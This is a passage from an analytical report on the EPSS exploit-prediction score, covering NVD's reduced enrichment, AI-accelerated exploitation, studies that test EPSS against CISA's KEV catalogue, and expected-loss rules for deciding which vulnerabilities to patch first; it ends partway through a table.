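The growth has also reduced the information available about each flaw. NVD used to try to add a severity score, a weakness type and a list of affected products to every CVE. On 15 April 2026, NIST (2026) announced that it would do this only for priority cases, such as flaws that could have widespread effects. It had processed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but was still falling behind. It moved the unprocessed CVEs from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category and stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that assigned the CVE had already supplied one.

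Version 3 took its vendor names, weakness types and CVSS metrics from NVD. These make up 1,299 of its 1,477 features, or 88%. A missing entry can greatly change a forecast. Under the 2019 formula, BlueKeep's first-day forecast was 9.6%, but it would have been 0.9% without the product data that identify Microsoft as the vendor.

Since version 4, the developers have used information from the CVE records as a backup, which should prevent the worst of these errors. But the backup information can differ from what it replaces. *Ties at the Top* (2026) ranks vulnerabilities by CVSS and by EPSS and checks which ranking catches more later additions to KEV. Most of its CVSS scores came from providers other than NVD, and leaving those scores out changed the results. The study does not establish whether NIST's new policy had any effect.

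NIST's priorities may cause a subtler problem. NIST has always put KEV entries first, so a complete NVD record is now more likely to mean that attackers have already used the flaw. A model trained before April 2026 learned from records whose completeness had less to do with exploitation. Retraining on newer data would let the model adjust, but only after enough months of outcomes have accumulated.

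### Faster exploitation

Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's research, Mythos Preview turned newly disclosed flaws into working exploits in hours instead of weeks. Patches make exploits easier to write, because comparing the old and new code reveals what the maker changed. Attackers also appear to be getting faster. According to VulnCheck, the time it takes for a flaw to become known as exploited fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

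Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (10 April 2026) advises defenders to patch everything in KEV immediately and then everything above a chosen EPSS threshold, but it does not suggest a threshold. Anthropic also recommends patching internet-facing applications within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available, and expects the number of reported flaws to grow tenfold over about two years.

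The advice makes sense for a long backlog, where the evidence about each flaw has had time to build up. It is weaker for flaws published the same morning, because references, discussion and public exploit code take days or weeks to appear, and the free scores change only once a day. If an attacker can produce an exploit within hours, the attack may come before the score rises.

Easier exploit development could also weaken the model's most important group of inputs. Published exploit code has been a good warning sign partly because writing it took skill and effort, which people put into flaws that interested them. If AI can write an exploit for almost any flaw, attackers can make their own, so a lack of public code will be less reassuring. Code that is published may also be a weaker warning sign. None of the published tests yet measures this possible effect, but it gives the developers a reason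 to retrain more often than every fifteen to twenty-four months, the gaps before the last two versions.

### Whether attackers could respond to the scores

EPSS scores are public, so attackers can read them. Empirical Security says more than 100 vendors use its models in their products. Wider use gives attackers more reason to pay attention to the scores.

In 2023, Jacobs and colleagues considered two ways attackers might respond to the model. Attackers could manipulate its inputs, for example through posts on GitHub or Twitter, or switch to flaws with low scores, expecting defenders to leave these open for longer. Jacobs and colleagues knew of no evidence that either had happened.

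It is easier to manipulate a flaw's score upward than downward. Anyone can add noise that makes an unimportant flaw look threatening and wastes defenders' time, but an attacker trying to hide a dangerous flaw cannot delete other people's references or exploit code. Jacobs and colleagues also argue that using many separate sources limits the influence of any one of them.

Many low-scoring flaws score low because they affect few machines, are hard to exploit or have no ready-made exploit. Attackers therefore gain by switching to them only if the longer delay in patching outweighs these disadvantages. AI makes exploits easier to write but does not increase the number of machines a flaw affects. Attackers would have the strongest incentive to target flaws just below a cutoff that many organisations share, which is another reason not to copy a number like 0.088 from an article.

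If attackers did change their targets, the sensors should record more exploitation of low-scoring flaws than forecast, and retraining would then raise the scores of similar flaws. Such a shift could explain Version 3's slow decline, but so could ordinary drift. Distinguishing the two would require evidence of attackers' intentions or a comparison of flaws just above and just below a widely used cutoff.

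## Checking the forecast against lists of known exploited vulnerabilities

The developers tested EPSS on exploitation records that outsiders cannot see. Outside researchers need a public record of attacks to check the forecasts, and most have used KEV, CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Every KEV entry has a date, and FIRST archives daily EPSS scores, so researchers can look up a flaw's scores from before CISA listed it.

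### What changes when KEV is the outcome

CISA adds a flaw to KEV only if it meets four conditions, according to Beardsley, who used to head the KEV section there. The flaw must have a CVE identifier and a reasonable remedy, the product must matter to US federal civilian interests, and CISA must have evidence of exploitation, either its own or from a source it trusts. A flaw that fails any of these conditions stays off the list even if attackers use it. CVE-2022-21894, known as BlackLotus, was still missing in early 2026 because it had no straightforward remedy.

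KEV therefore omits most CVEs with recorded exploitation. In their December 2022 test, Jacobs and colleagues found that KEV contained only 5.9% of the nearly 8,000 CVEs with a recorded exploitation attempt that month. About 53% of the KEV entries had such an attempt. Empirical Security's *The Knowing Machine* reports that by 2026 the company was tracking more than 17,700 exploited CVEs, about ten times as many as KEV listed.

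Other lists use different criteria for inclusion. Gordeychik (2026), in *UPS Meets Patch Queues*, counts 888 flaws that VulnCheck added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, compared with 245 that CISA added to KEV. Both organizations added 196 of the same flaws that year, and VulnCheck typically added them about two days earlier.

CISA may list a flaw long after the first attack. Parla (2024), in *Efficacy of EPSS in High Severity CVEs found in CISA KEV*, describes a flaw in Apache Flink, a data-processing program. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported extensive attacks between November 2020 and January 2021, but CISA did not list the flaw until May 2024. EPSS gave it a 90% score from March 2023, fourteen months before the KEV listing but more than two years after the reported attacks.

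KEV also grows slowly, by about 20 entries a month in 2025, so a test on a few months of new CVEs may have only a dozen positive cases. Nor can KEV be used to check whether the probabilities are accurate. If EPSS gives 100 flaws a 30% chance each of an exploitation attempt, attackers should try to exploit about 30 of them, but CISA would probably list far fewer.

EPSS uses KEV listings as an input, so only scores from before a vulnerability was listed are a fair test. By Beardsley's count, 37% of the 1,488 KEV entries had a score above 90% on 14 January 2026. CISA had already listed all of these vulnerabilities by then, so this figure doesn't show how well EPSS forecasts exploitation.

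### A comparison at a fixed budget

*Ties at the Top*, a November 2026 study by Gianluca Martinuz and Paolo Ceravolo, handles the timing most carefully. For each CVE, they reconstructed the CVSS and EPSS scores that a defender would have seen 30 days after NVD published it. They removed CVEs already in KEV, ranked the rest by each score, and selected the top 5% of each ranking. They then counted how many of these CISA added to KEV in the next 180 days.

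They did this for CVEs published from 17 March to 31 December 2025, and again for the first three months of 2026. Every EPSS score came from version 4. The last row shows what choosing 5% at random would catch on average.

| | 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVEs ranked | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Selected by each ranking | 1,919 | 758 |
| Later added to KEV | 40 | 11 |
| Caught by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Caught by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
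| Caught by both | 2 | 2 |
| Missed by both | 21 | 6 |
| Expected from random choice | 2 | 0.6 |

The 2025 result favours EPSS, which caught 14 CVEs that CVSS missed and missed 3 that CVSS caught. If each of these 17 had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would happen about 1.3% of the time. Martinuz and Ceravolo ran no significance test, because outcomes for related flaws may depend on each other. The early 2026 result favours CVSS by one flaw, which is no evidence of a difference.

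More than half of the flaws that CISA later listed were in neither selection. For 2025, combining the two selections would have meant handling 3,570 CVEs and would have caught 19 of the 40 flaws. Doubling the EPSS selection to 10% would have meant handling 3,837 CVEs and would have caught 20, so adding the severity ranking had little advantage over extending the EPSS selection. Adding the severity ranking helped more in early 2026, when the combined selections caught 5 of the 11 flaws and the doubled EPSS selection caught 3, the same number as the original EPSS selection.

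The 30-day wait also affects the result. By the end of it, CISA had listed 92 of the 2025 CVEs, more than twice as many as it added in the following 180 days. Excluding these is right, because a listing that has already happened can't be forecast, but it leaves out the flaws that attackers used soonest. When Martinuz and Ceravolo repeated the test at seven days, EPSS flagged 23 of 60 in 2025 and CVSS flagged 14. In early 2026, EPSS flagged 6 of 16 and CVSS flagged 5.

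The scores for CVE-2025-68613, one of the 2025 flaws, changed considerably in those three weeks. At seven days it had a CVSS score of 9.9 and an EPSS score of 3.5%, and it was in both the CVSS and EPSS selections. By day 30 NVD had supplied its own rating of 8.8, which removed the flaw from the CVSS selection, while its EPSS score had risen to 63.8%. CISA listed it on 11 March 2026.

### Ties at 9.8

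The CVSS results depend heavily on how the study broke ties. CVSS scores have one decimal place, so there are at most 101 possible values, and thousands of CVEs share the common ones. In the 2025 data, the 241 CVEs that scored above 9.8 filled only 13% of the selection. Martinuz and Ceravolo filled the other 1,678 places from 3,743 CVEs that all scored exactly 9.8, taking the earliest published first.

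To show how much this matters, they calculated the fewest and the most flaws that CVSS could have caught under any other choice among the tied CVEs. Let a be the number of later-listed CVEs above the tie, T the number of tied CVEs, q the number of later-listed CVEs among them, and r the number of places left. The limits, which they call capture bounds, are

minimum = a + max(0, r − (T − q))

maximum = a + min(r, q)

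For 2025, a is 3 and q is 6. The minimum is 3 because there were more than enough unlisted CVEs to fill every remaining place, and the maximum is 9 because there was room for all six listed ones. Even someone who knew the outcomes when choosing among the tied CVEs would have caught fewer than the 16 that EPSS caught.

In early 2026, CVSS could have caught from 1 to 5 of the later-listed CVEs, depending on how ties were broken, and EPSS caught 3. One later-listed CVE had a CVSS score above 9.8 and four scored exactly 9.8. The 589 places left for CVEs tied at 9.8 went to those published by 11 February, which happened to include three of the four. If those places had been filled at random from the tied CVEs, CVSS would have caught 2.6 on average. By a rough calculation, it would have caught more than EPSS in 19% of such draws, the same number in 35% and fewer in 46%.

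The bounds cover the choice among tied CVEs. They are not confidence intervals, because they don't account for chance in which flaws attackers used and CISA listed. EPSS has far smaller ties, with 1 to 19 CVEs at the cutoff, and breaking them differently never changed its count at 30 days.

The CVSS results also depended on who assigned the scores. When Martinuz and Ceravolo used only NVD's scores, CVSS caught 1 flaw instead of 5 in 2025 and none instead of 4 in early 2026.

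### Scores just before listing

A simpler test is to check what scores KEV entries had before they were listed. Parla examined 250 flaws that CISA added to KEV between March 2023 and July 2024. More than two thirds had an EPSS score below 36% just before listing. That cutoff comes from the developers' December 2022 test, where it covered 67.8% of the CVEs with recorded exploitation.

Parla looked more closely at the 90 flaws with a severity score of 9.0 or more. Of the 33 published before 2023, all but two had high forecast scores before CISA listed them. Of the 57 newer ones, 42 had consistently low forecast scores, mostly below 10%. References and exploit code for the older flaws had had years to accumulate, and some of those flaws, like the one in Apache Flink, had been under attack long before the listing.

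*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, by Viktoria Koscinski and colleagues, covers all 1,226 flaws in KEV at the time of the study. They took each flaw's EPSS score at the start of each month and recorded the highest one before the flaw was listed. That score reached 50% for only 19.9% of the flaws and 90% for 8.3%, while 22.4% had no score. They conclude that EPSS rarely predicted exploitation.

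Monthly scores make this result look somewhat worse than it was. A flaw published on the 5th of a month and listed on the 12th has no start-of-month score from before its listing, even if EPSS scored it on the 6th. The 50% cutoff is also very high for a rare event. A 10% forecast is far above that of a typical flaw, and a defender may well act on it.

Gordeychik's Russian-language article for CyberOK, the security company he heads, uses lower cutoffs and also measures how much work they create. He took the 245 flaws added to KEV in 2025 and looked up the score each had on the day it was listed. He could find no score for 42 of them and counted these as missed. The last column gives the share of all 37,907 CVEs with a 2025 identifier that scored at or above the cutoff on 29 December.

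| EPSS cutoff | KEV additions at or above it | Share of the 245 | Share of all 2025 CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 132 | 54% | 23% |
| 1% | 78 | 32% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 55 | 22% | 0.95% |

The 1% cutoff missed two thirds of the KEV additions, which is a serious weakness in a rule for deciding what defenders can ignore. But it caught about eleven times as many of them as a random selection of the same size would have. The comparison is rough, since some of the 245 flaws were older than 2025.

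The English summary, SCADA StrangeLove's *EPSS, KEV, and the Joy of Predicting the Past* (2025), states that a 10% cutoff misses half of KEV, but the counts in the table show that the cutoff missed more than three quarters.

### Whether the score rises before or after the listing

Two security vendors have studied when EPSS scores rise. Both sell products to the same defenders, so their methods need checking. *The KEV gap*, written by Arve Kjoelen for the security company Barracuda, covers the 740 flaws added to KEV since the start of 2023 and identifies the first day each one's EPSS score passed 10%. The score passed 10% before the KEV listing for 19% of the flaws, after it for 57%, and never for 23%. When the score passed 10% before the listing, it did so 201 days earlier on average.

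The method is reasonable, but it doesn't count how many unlisted flaws also passed 10%, so it doesn't measure false alarms. It also counts a score as a warning even if the score passed 10% years earlier and then fell back. Kjoelen dates the switch to version 4 to September 2025 instead of March, so the article's comparison of results before and after the switch is unreliable.

Tally Netzer (2026), in *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late*, studied 22 of the 122 flaws that CISA added to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities between October 2025 and March 2026. The typical score changed 121 times as much after listing as before it, and all 22 scores rose on the second day after listing. Netzer is a marketing director at Nucleus, which sells a competing threat rating, and does not explain how the company chose the 22 flaws, so the figure of 121 deserves little weight.

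The scores almost certainly rose on the second day because of the listing itself, since attacks on 22 different flaws would not all become visible exactly two days after a CISA announcement. Beardsley calls this effect a "KEV tax" and proposes measuring it across the whole catalogue by comparing scores from the day before and the day after each listing.

If part of the rise comes from the listing, Kjoelen's 57% is hard to interpret. Some of those flaws might never have passed 10% if CISA had not listed them.

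Gordeychik's paper does count false alarms. It treats a weekly EPSS score at or above a cutoff as an alarm, and checks whether the alarm came before strong public evidence made a patch urgent. Among 308 flaws that became urgent in 2025, a cutoff of 30% gave an early alarm for 19%, or about 59, with a median warning of 21 days. It also gave about 440 alarms for other flaws. Raising the cutoff to 95% removed most of the false alarms but gave early warnings for only 5.5% of the urgent flaws. Some of the false alarms may concern flaws that attackers used without leaving public evidence. Gordeychik also proposes a rival method in the same paper.

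### Do other scoring systems do better?

Koscinski and colleagues also compared EPSS with CVSS, SSVC and the Exploitability Index on 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) is a decision tree whose CISA version sorts flaws into four levels of urgency. The Exploitability Index combines a neural network's analysis of the flaw's description with the product's history of exploits.

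The four systems disagreed widely, with only five flaws appearing in the top 100 of all four. Ties also made the rankings harder to compare, because 198 flaws had to count as the CVSS "top 20".

Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was close to 0 for every pair of different systems. This overstates the disagreement between CVSS and EPSS because the study sorted the scores into ten bins of equal width before calculating kappa. CVSS gave more than half of the flaws a score of 7 or more, while EPSS gave most of them very low probabilities, so the bins would rarely match even if both systems ranked the flaws in the same order. The rank correlation between the two was weak to moderate.

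Scores can disagree without being wrong, since a severe flaw can be unlikely to attract attacks. But disagreement creates a practical problem for an organisation whose tools use different scores. Hellsten and colleagues found similar disagreement on their reconstructed power-grid network and suggest combining several scores.

Thirteen of the 600 flaws were in KEV. CVSS gave twelve of them at least 7.0, while EPSS scored nine below 10% and one above 70%, and had no score for the other three. Koscinski and colleagues count this in favour of CVSS. But a cutoff of 7.0 selects more than half of all flaws, so it should catch about seven of the thirteen by chance, and the study does not compare the systems here with the same number of flaws selected by each. SSVC cannot be tested this way because the assessors used KEV to decide whether a flaw was under active exploitation.

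A score can also be fitted to KEV directly. Hellsten and colleagues describe Lockheed Martin's IronMiner, a regression that uses 26 inputs to estimate whether a flaw is in KEV. They report that it identifies 87.3% of the high-threat flaws in the catalogue. Its sources include official advisories and signs of active exploitation, so the figure doesn't measure how many it would have identified before CISA did.

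### The developers' reply

Jay Jacobs answered the critics in a post for Cyentia Institute in November 2023. As he understands it, CISA's staff vet each KEV entry by hand at a single point in time, while EPSS is trained on dated reports of attacks and forecasts what its partners' sensors will record next. The two should often agree, but there is no reason to expect that they always will.

He argues in part that attacks stop. Just under 100 of the KEV flaws that the partners had ever seen exploited showed no activity in September 2023, so a low score for such a flaw may be correct. This is a good reply to people who look up today's scores for old KEV entries, but it does not apply to Parla, Gordeychik, or Martinuz and Ceravolo, who all used scores from on or before the day of listing.

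Jacobs also writes that low-scoring flaws tend to require access to the machine or an existing account, or to lack published exploit code. Beardsley's figures fit this account. The ten lowest-scoring KEV entries in January 2026, with scores as low as 0.018%, were all in Apple products, and eight were in WebKit, the component that displays web pages. Attackers usually aim such exploits at specific people, including journalists and activists.

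For most companies, a score like that is a fair guide to what they will face. It is no use to a newsroom whose reporters are likely targets, because the forecast covers activity that a broad network of sensors can record. Risk Based Prioritization's *EPSS and CISA KEV* quotes FIRST's own advice that evidence of exploitation "should supersede anything EPSS has to say". That advice helps the newsroom only after someone has found and reported the attack.

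The reply is weaker for flaws in internet-facing systems. CVE-2025-14847, known as MongoBleed, lets an attacker read data from a MongoDB database server over the network without an account. On the day CISA listed it, its score was 0.041%, lower than the scores of about 88% of all CVEs. Parla describes two flaws in Confluence, Atlassian's document-sharing program, that attackers used for ransomware and that had public exploit code before their scores passed 36%. These low scores can't be explained by a need for local access or a lack of exploit code.

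KEV covers only 5.9% of recorded exploitation, which partly supports the developers, since EPSS could do badly on KEV and still forecast most of the other 94% well. But a defender might reasonably care more about KEV, because CISA lists a flaw only after an analyst has looked at the evidence, while the sensor records count even a single failed attempt on a decoy machine as exploitation.

### Missed, late or a different event

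A low score before a KEV listing can come from three different faults, and each calls for a different remedy.

EPSS may have missed an event of the kind it forecasts with CVE-2024-21762, a flaw in Fortinet's FortiOS, firewall and remote-access software that often faces the internet. EPSS scored the flaw near zero for the six months that Parla followed it, although CISA had listed it as exploited and Fortinet's own sensors supply EPSS with data. Better inputs or labels might prevent such cases, but some misses are unavoidable even for a well-calibrated model. If 30,000 flaws each have a 0.1% chance of an exploitation attempt, attackers will try about 30 of them on average, and each will look like a failed forecast afterwards.

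The score may also have risen too late. CVE-2025-0108 had a score of 0.043% when CISA listed it and later reached 94%. The listing probably caused some of that rise, but a score this high suggests the model's inputs included other strong evidence by then. More frequent updates would help only if that evidence was public before the attacks.

EPSS cannot warn of many flaws before attackers exploit them. Kjoelen found that, of the KEV vulnerabilities published since 2022, CISA listed 48% within a week of publication. Attackers had almost certainly begun exploiting most of these before or just as they became public, when EPSS had not yet scored them.

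In other cases, the attack is outside what EPSS forecasts, such as an exploit sent to one journalist's phone. Retraining the model on data from the same sensors will not raise the scores of such flaws, so defenders concerned about them need another source of information.

Outsiders can seldom tell whether the forecast missed an attack or the sensors never recorded one, because the sensor records are private. The FortiOS flaw could be either case. The developers could settle many such cases by comparing the dates of recorded attempts with the archived scores.

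## Using the probability to decide what to fix

A defender can multiply the probability that a vulnerability will be exploited by the loss that would result, compare this expected loss with the cost of a repair, and add up the expected losses for many vulnerabilities. A severity rating cannot replace the probability in these calculations, although several rules used in practice combine the rating with other evidence.

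### When a repair is worth its cost

Suppose a defender can fix a vulnerability today or leave it for the next routine round of patching in 30 days. Fixing it today costs C more than waiting, because of extra staff time, hurried testing and downtime. Waiting leaves a probability p that an attack succeeds in the meantime and causes a loss of L. The average loss from waiting is p × L, so fixing the flaw today is cheaper on average when

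p × L > C

Hurrying a fix is worthwhile when p > C/L, where p is the probability of an attack, C is the cost of hurrying, and L is the loss an attack would cause. The right cutoff therefore depends on the machine. If hurrying costs $2,000, the cutoff is 0.4% for a machine where an attack would cost $500,000, and 20% for one where it would cost $10,000.

The next table applies the rule to two flaws, using invented losses and costs. For now, the example treats the forecast as the probability of a successful attack on the defender's own machine.

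| | CVSS 9.8 | CVSS 7.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the next 30 days | 0.2% | 30% |
| Loss if an attack succeeds | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Average loss from waiting | $1,000 | $30,000 |
| Extra cost of fixing today | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Cheaper choice | Wait | Fix today |

The more severe flaw can be fixed later, even though an attack on it would cost five times as much. Its average loss would equal the other flaw's only if an attack on it cost $15 million.

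The rule needs well-calibrated probabilities as well as a good ranking. If the true chance for the first flaw were 0.4%, waiting would no longer save anything. The rule also assumes that the organisation cares only about average losses. If a $500,000 loss would bankrupt a small firm, the firm might reasonably pay more than $1,000 to avoid a 0.2% chance of it, as people do when they buy insurance.

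### From exploitation somewhere to a loss on one network

EPSS forecasts whether any sensor anywhere will record an attempt to exploit the vulnerability, so its score is not the p in the rule. In 2019 Jacobs and colleagues described their scores as estimates of "threats, rather than true risks". They had no information about a firm's assets, its other defences or its cost of patching.

To get from the score to p, the defender needs two more probabilities:

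p = P(exploited somewhere) × P(tried here, if exploited somewhere) × P(succeeds, if tried here)

If the 7.2 flaw has a 10% chance of being tried on this network and half of such attempts would succeed, p is 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.50, or 1.5%. The average loss from waiting falls from $30,000 to $1,500, which makes waiting cheaper than fixing the flaw today. If the chance of an attempt here were 40%, p would be 6%, and fixing it today would again be cheaper. Most CVEs that are exploited reach only a small share of organisations, so the chance of an attempt at any one organisation is often small.

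If the two local probabilities are the same for every flaw on a machine, they affect how many flaws are worth fixing early but not the order of the flaws. Rough local estimates are therefore less of a problem for a team that works down a ranked list than for a team that applies a cutoff.

The formula also leaves out attacks that no sensor records. Spring (CERT/CC, 2022) adds that organisations unable to check how well EPSS fits their own networks would probably gain more from a better inventory of their machines than from adopting EPSS.

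Few organisations can estimate these quantities for every flaw. *Assessing Vulnerability Risks*, from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, says in-depth analysis may be the most effective approach but is impractical for systems with thousands of vulnerabilities. A workable compromise is to set the loss and the exposure once for each group of machines, such as payment servers or office laptops, and let only the forecast vary from flaw to flaw.

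### Ranking under a fixed budget

When staff hours are limited, fixing one flaw means leaving another unfixed, so the defender should rank flaws by the average loss avoided per hour of work. In this invented example, the team has ten hours, and the probabilities already include the local factors.

| Flaw | CVSS | Chance of a successful attack | Loss | Average loss | Hours to fix | Average loss avoided per hour |
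|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.8 | 0.1% | $500,000 | $500 | 6 | $83 |
| B | 9.1 | 0.5% | $200,000 | $1,000 | 4 | $250 |
| C | 8.1 | 2% | $200,000 | $4,000 | 10 | $400 |
| D | 7.2 | 3% | $100,000 | $3,000 | 2 | $1,500 |
| E | 6.5 | 4% | $50,000 | $2,000 | 4 | $500 |

A team that works in order of severity fixes A and B and avoids an average loss of $1,500. If it starts with the largest average loss, it spends all ten hours on C and avoids $4,000. If it ranks by the last column, it fixes D and E, skips C because it does not fit in the remaining four hours, and fixes B, avoiding $6,000 in total. Ranking by the last column can miss the best combination when a single job takes up much of the available time, but it comes close when the jobs are short.

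If every repair takes equally long, the team can rank vulnerabilities by average loss. If every exploited vulnerability would also cause the same loss, it can rank them by probability alone. Comparisons by efficiency and coverage treat both repair times and losses as equal.

### Adding up forecasts

Suppose a firm has 200 open flaws, each with a forecast 0.5% chance of being exploited. The expected number exploited is 200 × 0.005, or 1. This holds even if the outcomes are not independent, because expected values can always be added.

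The chance that attackers exploit at least one of the flaws does depend on how the outcomes are related. If they are independent, the chance that all 200 escape is 0.995²⁰⁰, or 37%, so the chance of at least one exploitation is 63%. Other relationships give very different answers:

| How the outcomes are related | Expected number exploited | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 63% |
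| Attackers exploit all 200 or none | 1 | 0.5% |
| Attackers always exploit exactly one | 1 | 100% |

Real flaws probably fall between the first two rows. Attackers interested in one vendor's product may use several of its flaws, and a toolkit can add exploits for several at once. The calculation that assumes independence then tends to overstate the chance of at least one exploitation and understate how bad the worst months are.

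FIRST's user guide presents this calculation as a way to apply EPSS to a server, a network or a whole organisation, and notes that it assumes independence. Risk Based Prioritization's *Grouped EPSS* gives an example in which a group of flaws has a 38.8% chance of at least one exploitation. It suggests ranking machines by this figure and finding the repairs that would lower it most. But 38.8% is the chance that somebody exploits at least one of those flaws somewhere, not the chance that attackers break into the machine. Summing the scores would also rank machines, without assuming independence.

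A team can also add up the forecasts for the flaws it postpones. Postponing each one may be sensible, but together they still carry some risk. If a team postpones 10,000 flaws with forecasts of 0.1% each, it should expect attackers to exploit about ten of them somewhere in the next 30 days.

The same reasoning applies when one software update fixes many flaws. An update that closes 60 flaws with forecasts of 0.1% each removes 0.06 expected exploitations, twice as many as an update that closes a single flaw with a forecast of 3%. A team that ranked updates only by their highest individual forecast would install the second update first.

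### From 30 days to a year

If a flaw has a 5% chance of exploitation in every 30-day period, and the periods are independent, the chance of at least one exploitation in twelve periods is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

Persistent exploitation breaks this calculation. Take 1,000 flaws with forecasts of 5% each, of which attackers exploit 50 every month:

| Flaws exploited each month | Exploited at least once in a year | Share |
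|---|---|---|
| Independent from month to month | about 460 | 46% |
| 33 exploited in an earlier month and 17 new | 50 + 11 × 17 = 237 | 24% |
| The same 50 every month | 50 | 5% |

The monthly forecasts are correct in all three rows, but the yearly figure depends on how many of the exploited flaws are new each month. A real forecast also changes as exploit code appears or interest fades.

The decision about the flaw rated 9.8 depends on the length of the window. Leaving it unpatched for 30 days costs $1,000 on average. Over a year, if the forecast stayed at 0.2%, the chance of exploitation could reach about 2.4% and the average loss about $12,000. The calculation therefore supports waiting for the next routine round of patching, but not leaving the flaw unpatched indefinitely.

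### NIST's estimate of past exploitation

Mell and Spring apply the same conversion to the past. Their Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV) formula combines a flaw's old EPSS scores into a probability that somebody has already observed its exploitation:

LEV = 1 − Π (1 − EPSSᵢ × dᵢ/30)

The symbol Π means the product of the terms for all the windows. EPSSᵢ is the score on the first day of window i, and dᵢ is the window's length, which is 30 days for every window except perhaps the last.

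Their example is CVE-2023-1730, a flaw in a plugin for the website software WordPress. Its highest score at the start of any of twenty consecutive windows was 16%, but the formula gives a 70% probability that the flaw has already been exploited. If the same circumstances determined the outcome in every window, the true probability could be as low as 16%.

Mell and Spring present the result as a minimum because they treat EPSS scores as lower bounds. However, each term in their derivation requires the chance of exploitation for a flaw not exploited in any earlier window. For those flaws, the average score is more likely to be too high. In the middle row of the last table, a flaw not yet exploited had only about a 2% chance of exploitation each month, not 5%, so the formula would give 46% when the true share was 24%.

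The totals also suggest that the formula overestimates. In January 2025, the LEV values for all 273,979 CVEs added up to an estimated 39,925 exploited vulnerabilities, or 14.6%. That is more than twice the roughly 17,700 that Empirical Security was tracking in 2026. Part of the excess may come from the scores of EPSS versions 1 and 2, which Mell and Spring consider less accurate. For the 66,125 CVEs published since version 3 began, the total was a more plausible 1,006, or 1.5%.

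Risk Based Prioritization's *Introduction to LEV* also rejects the independence assumption, because the sensor data show patterns over time. It criticises a second version of the formula, LEV2, which divides each score by 30 to get a daily probability. This makes little difference for low scores but understates the risk for high ones. A score of 90% becomes 3% a day, and thirty independent days at 3% give only a 60% chance of exploitation. The correct daily figure under independence is 1 − 0.1^(1/30), or 7.4%.

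Mell and Spring suggest using LEV to find flaws that may be missing from KEV, and to estimate how many are missing. LEV could help choose which flaws to investigate, since several hundred have values near 100% and many of those are not on the lists they checked. It cannot replace such a list, because even a 10% cutoff caught fewer than 60% of KEV entries. Mell and Spring state that the margin of error is unknown, and they are asking companies for exploitation records to test it.

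They also propose a combined score, which is the highest of a flaw's EPSS score, its LEV value and its KEV status, with a listing counted as 100%. Risk Based Prioritization objects that past exploitation does not guarantee exploitation in the next 30 days. Mell and Spring acknowledge that their score serves a broader goal that includes fixing flaws attackers used in the past. That goal is reasonable, but the combined score should not be used in the expected-loss rule. For the WordPress flaw, it would be 70%, although the latest forecast was 8%, so the estimated average loss from waiting would be almost nine times too large.

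### Why severity cannot enter the sums

CVSS is an ordinal scale, so its scores rank flaws by severity but do not measure the distances between them. A flaw scored 8.0 is rated more severe than one scored 4.0, but it does not necessarily do twice the damage. Multiplying the score by a probability therefore gives a number with no defined meaning.

CVSS scores and exploitation forecasts can rank flaws in opposite orders. For example, hypothetical flaw A could have a CVSS score of 9.0 and a 10% forecast probability of exploitation, while flaw B has a CVSS score of 5.0 and a 15% probability.

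| What is multiplied by the forecast | Flaw A | Flaw B | Fix first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The CVSS score | 0.90 | 0.75 | A |
| Losses of $1,000,000 for A and $100,000 for B | $100,000 | $15,000 | A |
| Losses of $120,000 for A and $100,000 for B | $12,000 | $15,000 | B |

In both sets of losses A does more damage than B, as the CVSS ranking implies, but the two sets give opposite answers about which to fix first. CVSS scores cannot show which set is closer to the truth, so a defender who multiplies CVSS scores by the forecasts is relying on an arbitrary scale.

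Spring also sees no justification for the calculation that turns an analyst's grades into a CVSS score, because the grades for each characteristic are themselves rankings. He accepts that EPSS produces genuine probabilities, but he disputes how its developers describe the event it predicts.

In their 2019 paper, Jacobs and colleagues considered three ways of using CVSS and EPSS scores. Replacing CVSS with EPSS in existing policies would be simple, but it would ignore severity. They called multiplying the scores "faulty" and advised against it. They chose to keep the scores separate, so that an organisation would first fix flaws that score high on both, postpone those that score low on both, and examine the rest in light of its own systems.

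Under this approach, the defender fixes the 7.2 flaw with a 30% forecast first and examines the 9.8 flaw with a 0.2% forecast more closely. The authors admitted that readers would probably find this unsatisfying as a complete method. The approach leaves the hardest cases to judgement. The expected-loss rule can settle them only if the defender estimates the loss in money or another unit that can be added up. CVSS can still inform that estimate, because its impact metrics distinguish, for example, a flaw that exposes a few records from one that gives an attacker full control.

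### Probability and percentile

EPSS publishes two numbers between 0 and 1 for each flaw. One is the probability of observing exploitation in the next 30 days, and the other is a percentile that ranks that probability against those of other flaws (Romanosky and Jacobs, *Probability, Percentiles, and Binning*).

Because most forecasts are very low, a modest probability can have a high percentile. According to the software company Minimus, which does not state the EPSS version, about 88% of flaws have a probability of 10% or less, a probability of 25% is at the 95th percentile, and one of 50% is at the 98th. A defender who mistook the 95th percentile for a 95% chance would overestimate the average loss almost fourfold.

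A flaw's percentile can also change while its probability stays the same. A flaw is at the 95th percentile if 15,000 of 300,000 flaws score higher. If vendors then publish another 100,000 flaws with very low scores, the flaw moves to about the 96th percentile, although attackers are no more likely to exploit it.

Percentiles are useful for controlling the amount of work, because a rule to fix the top 5% still selects about the same share of all CVEs after a new EPSS version shifts the probabilities. But the published percentile ranks each CVE against all others, including those in products the organisation doesn't run. A team that can fix 5% of its backlog should therefore rank its own flaws by probability and fix the top 5%.

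### A chain of KEV, EPSS and CVSS

Many organisations prefer a fixed rule to estimating losses. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (Shimizu and Hashimoto, 2025) proposes one that uses only free data. The rule first selects flaws that are in KEV or have an EPSS score of at least 8.8%, then checks whether their CVSS score is at least 7.0.

| Threat evidence | CVSS 7.0 or more | CVSS below 7.0 |
|---|---|---|
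| In KEV | Fix immediately, typically within days | Monitor |
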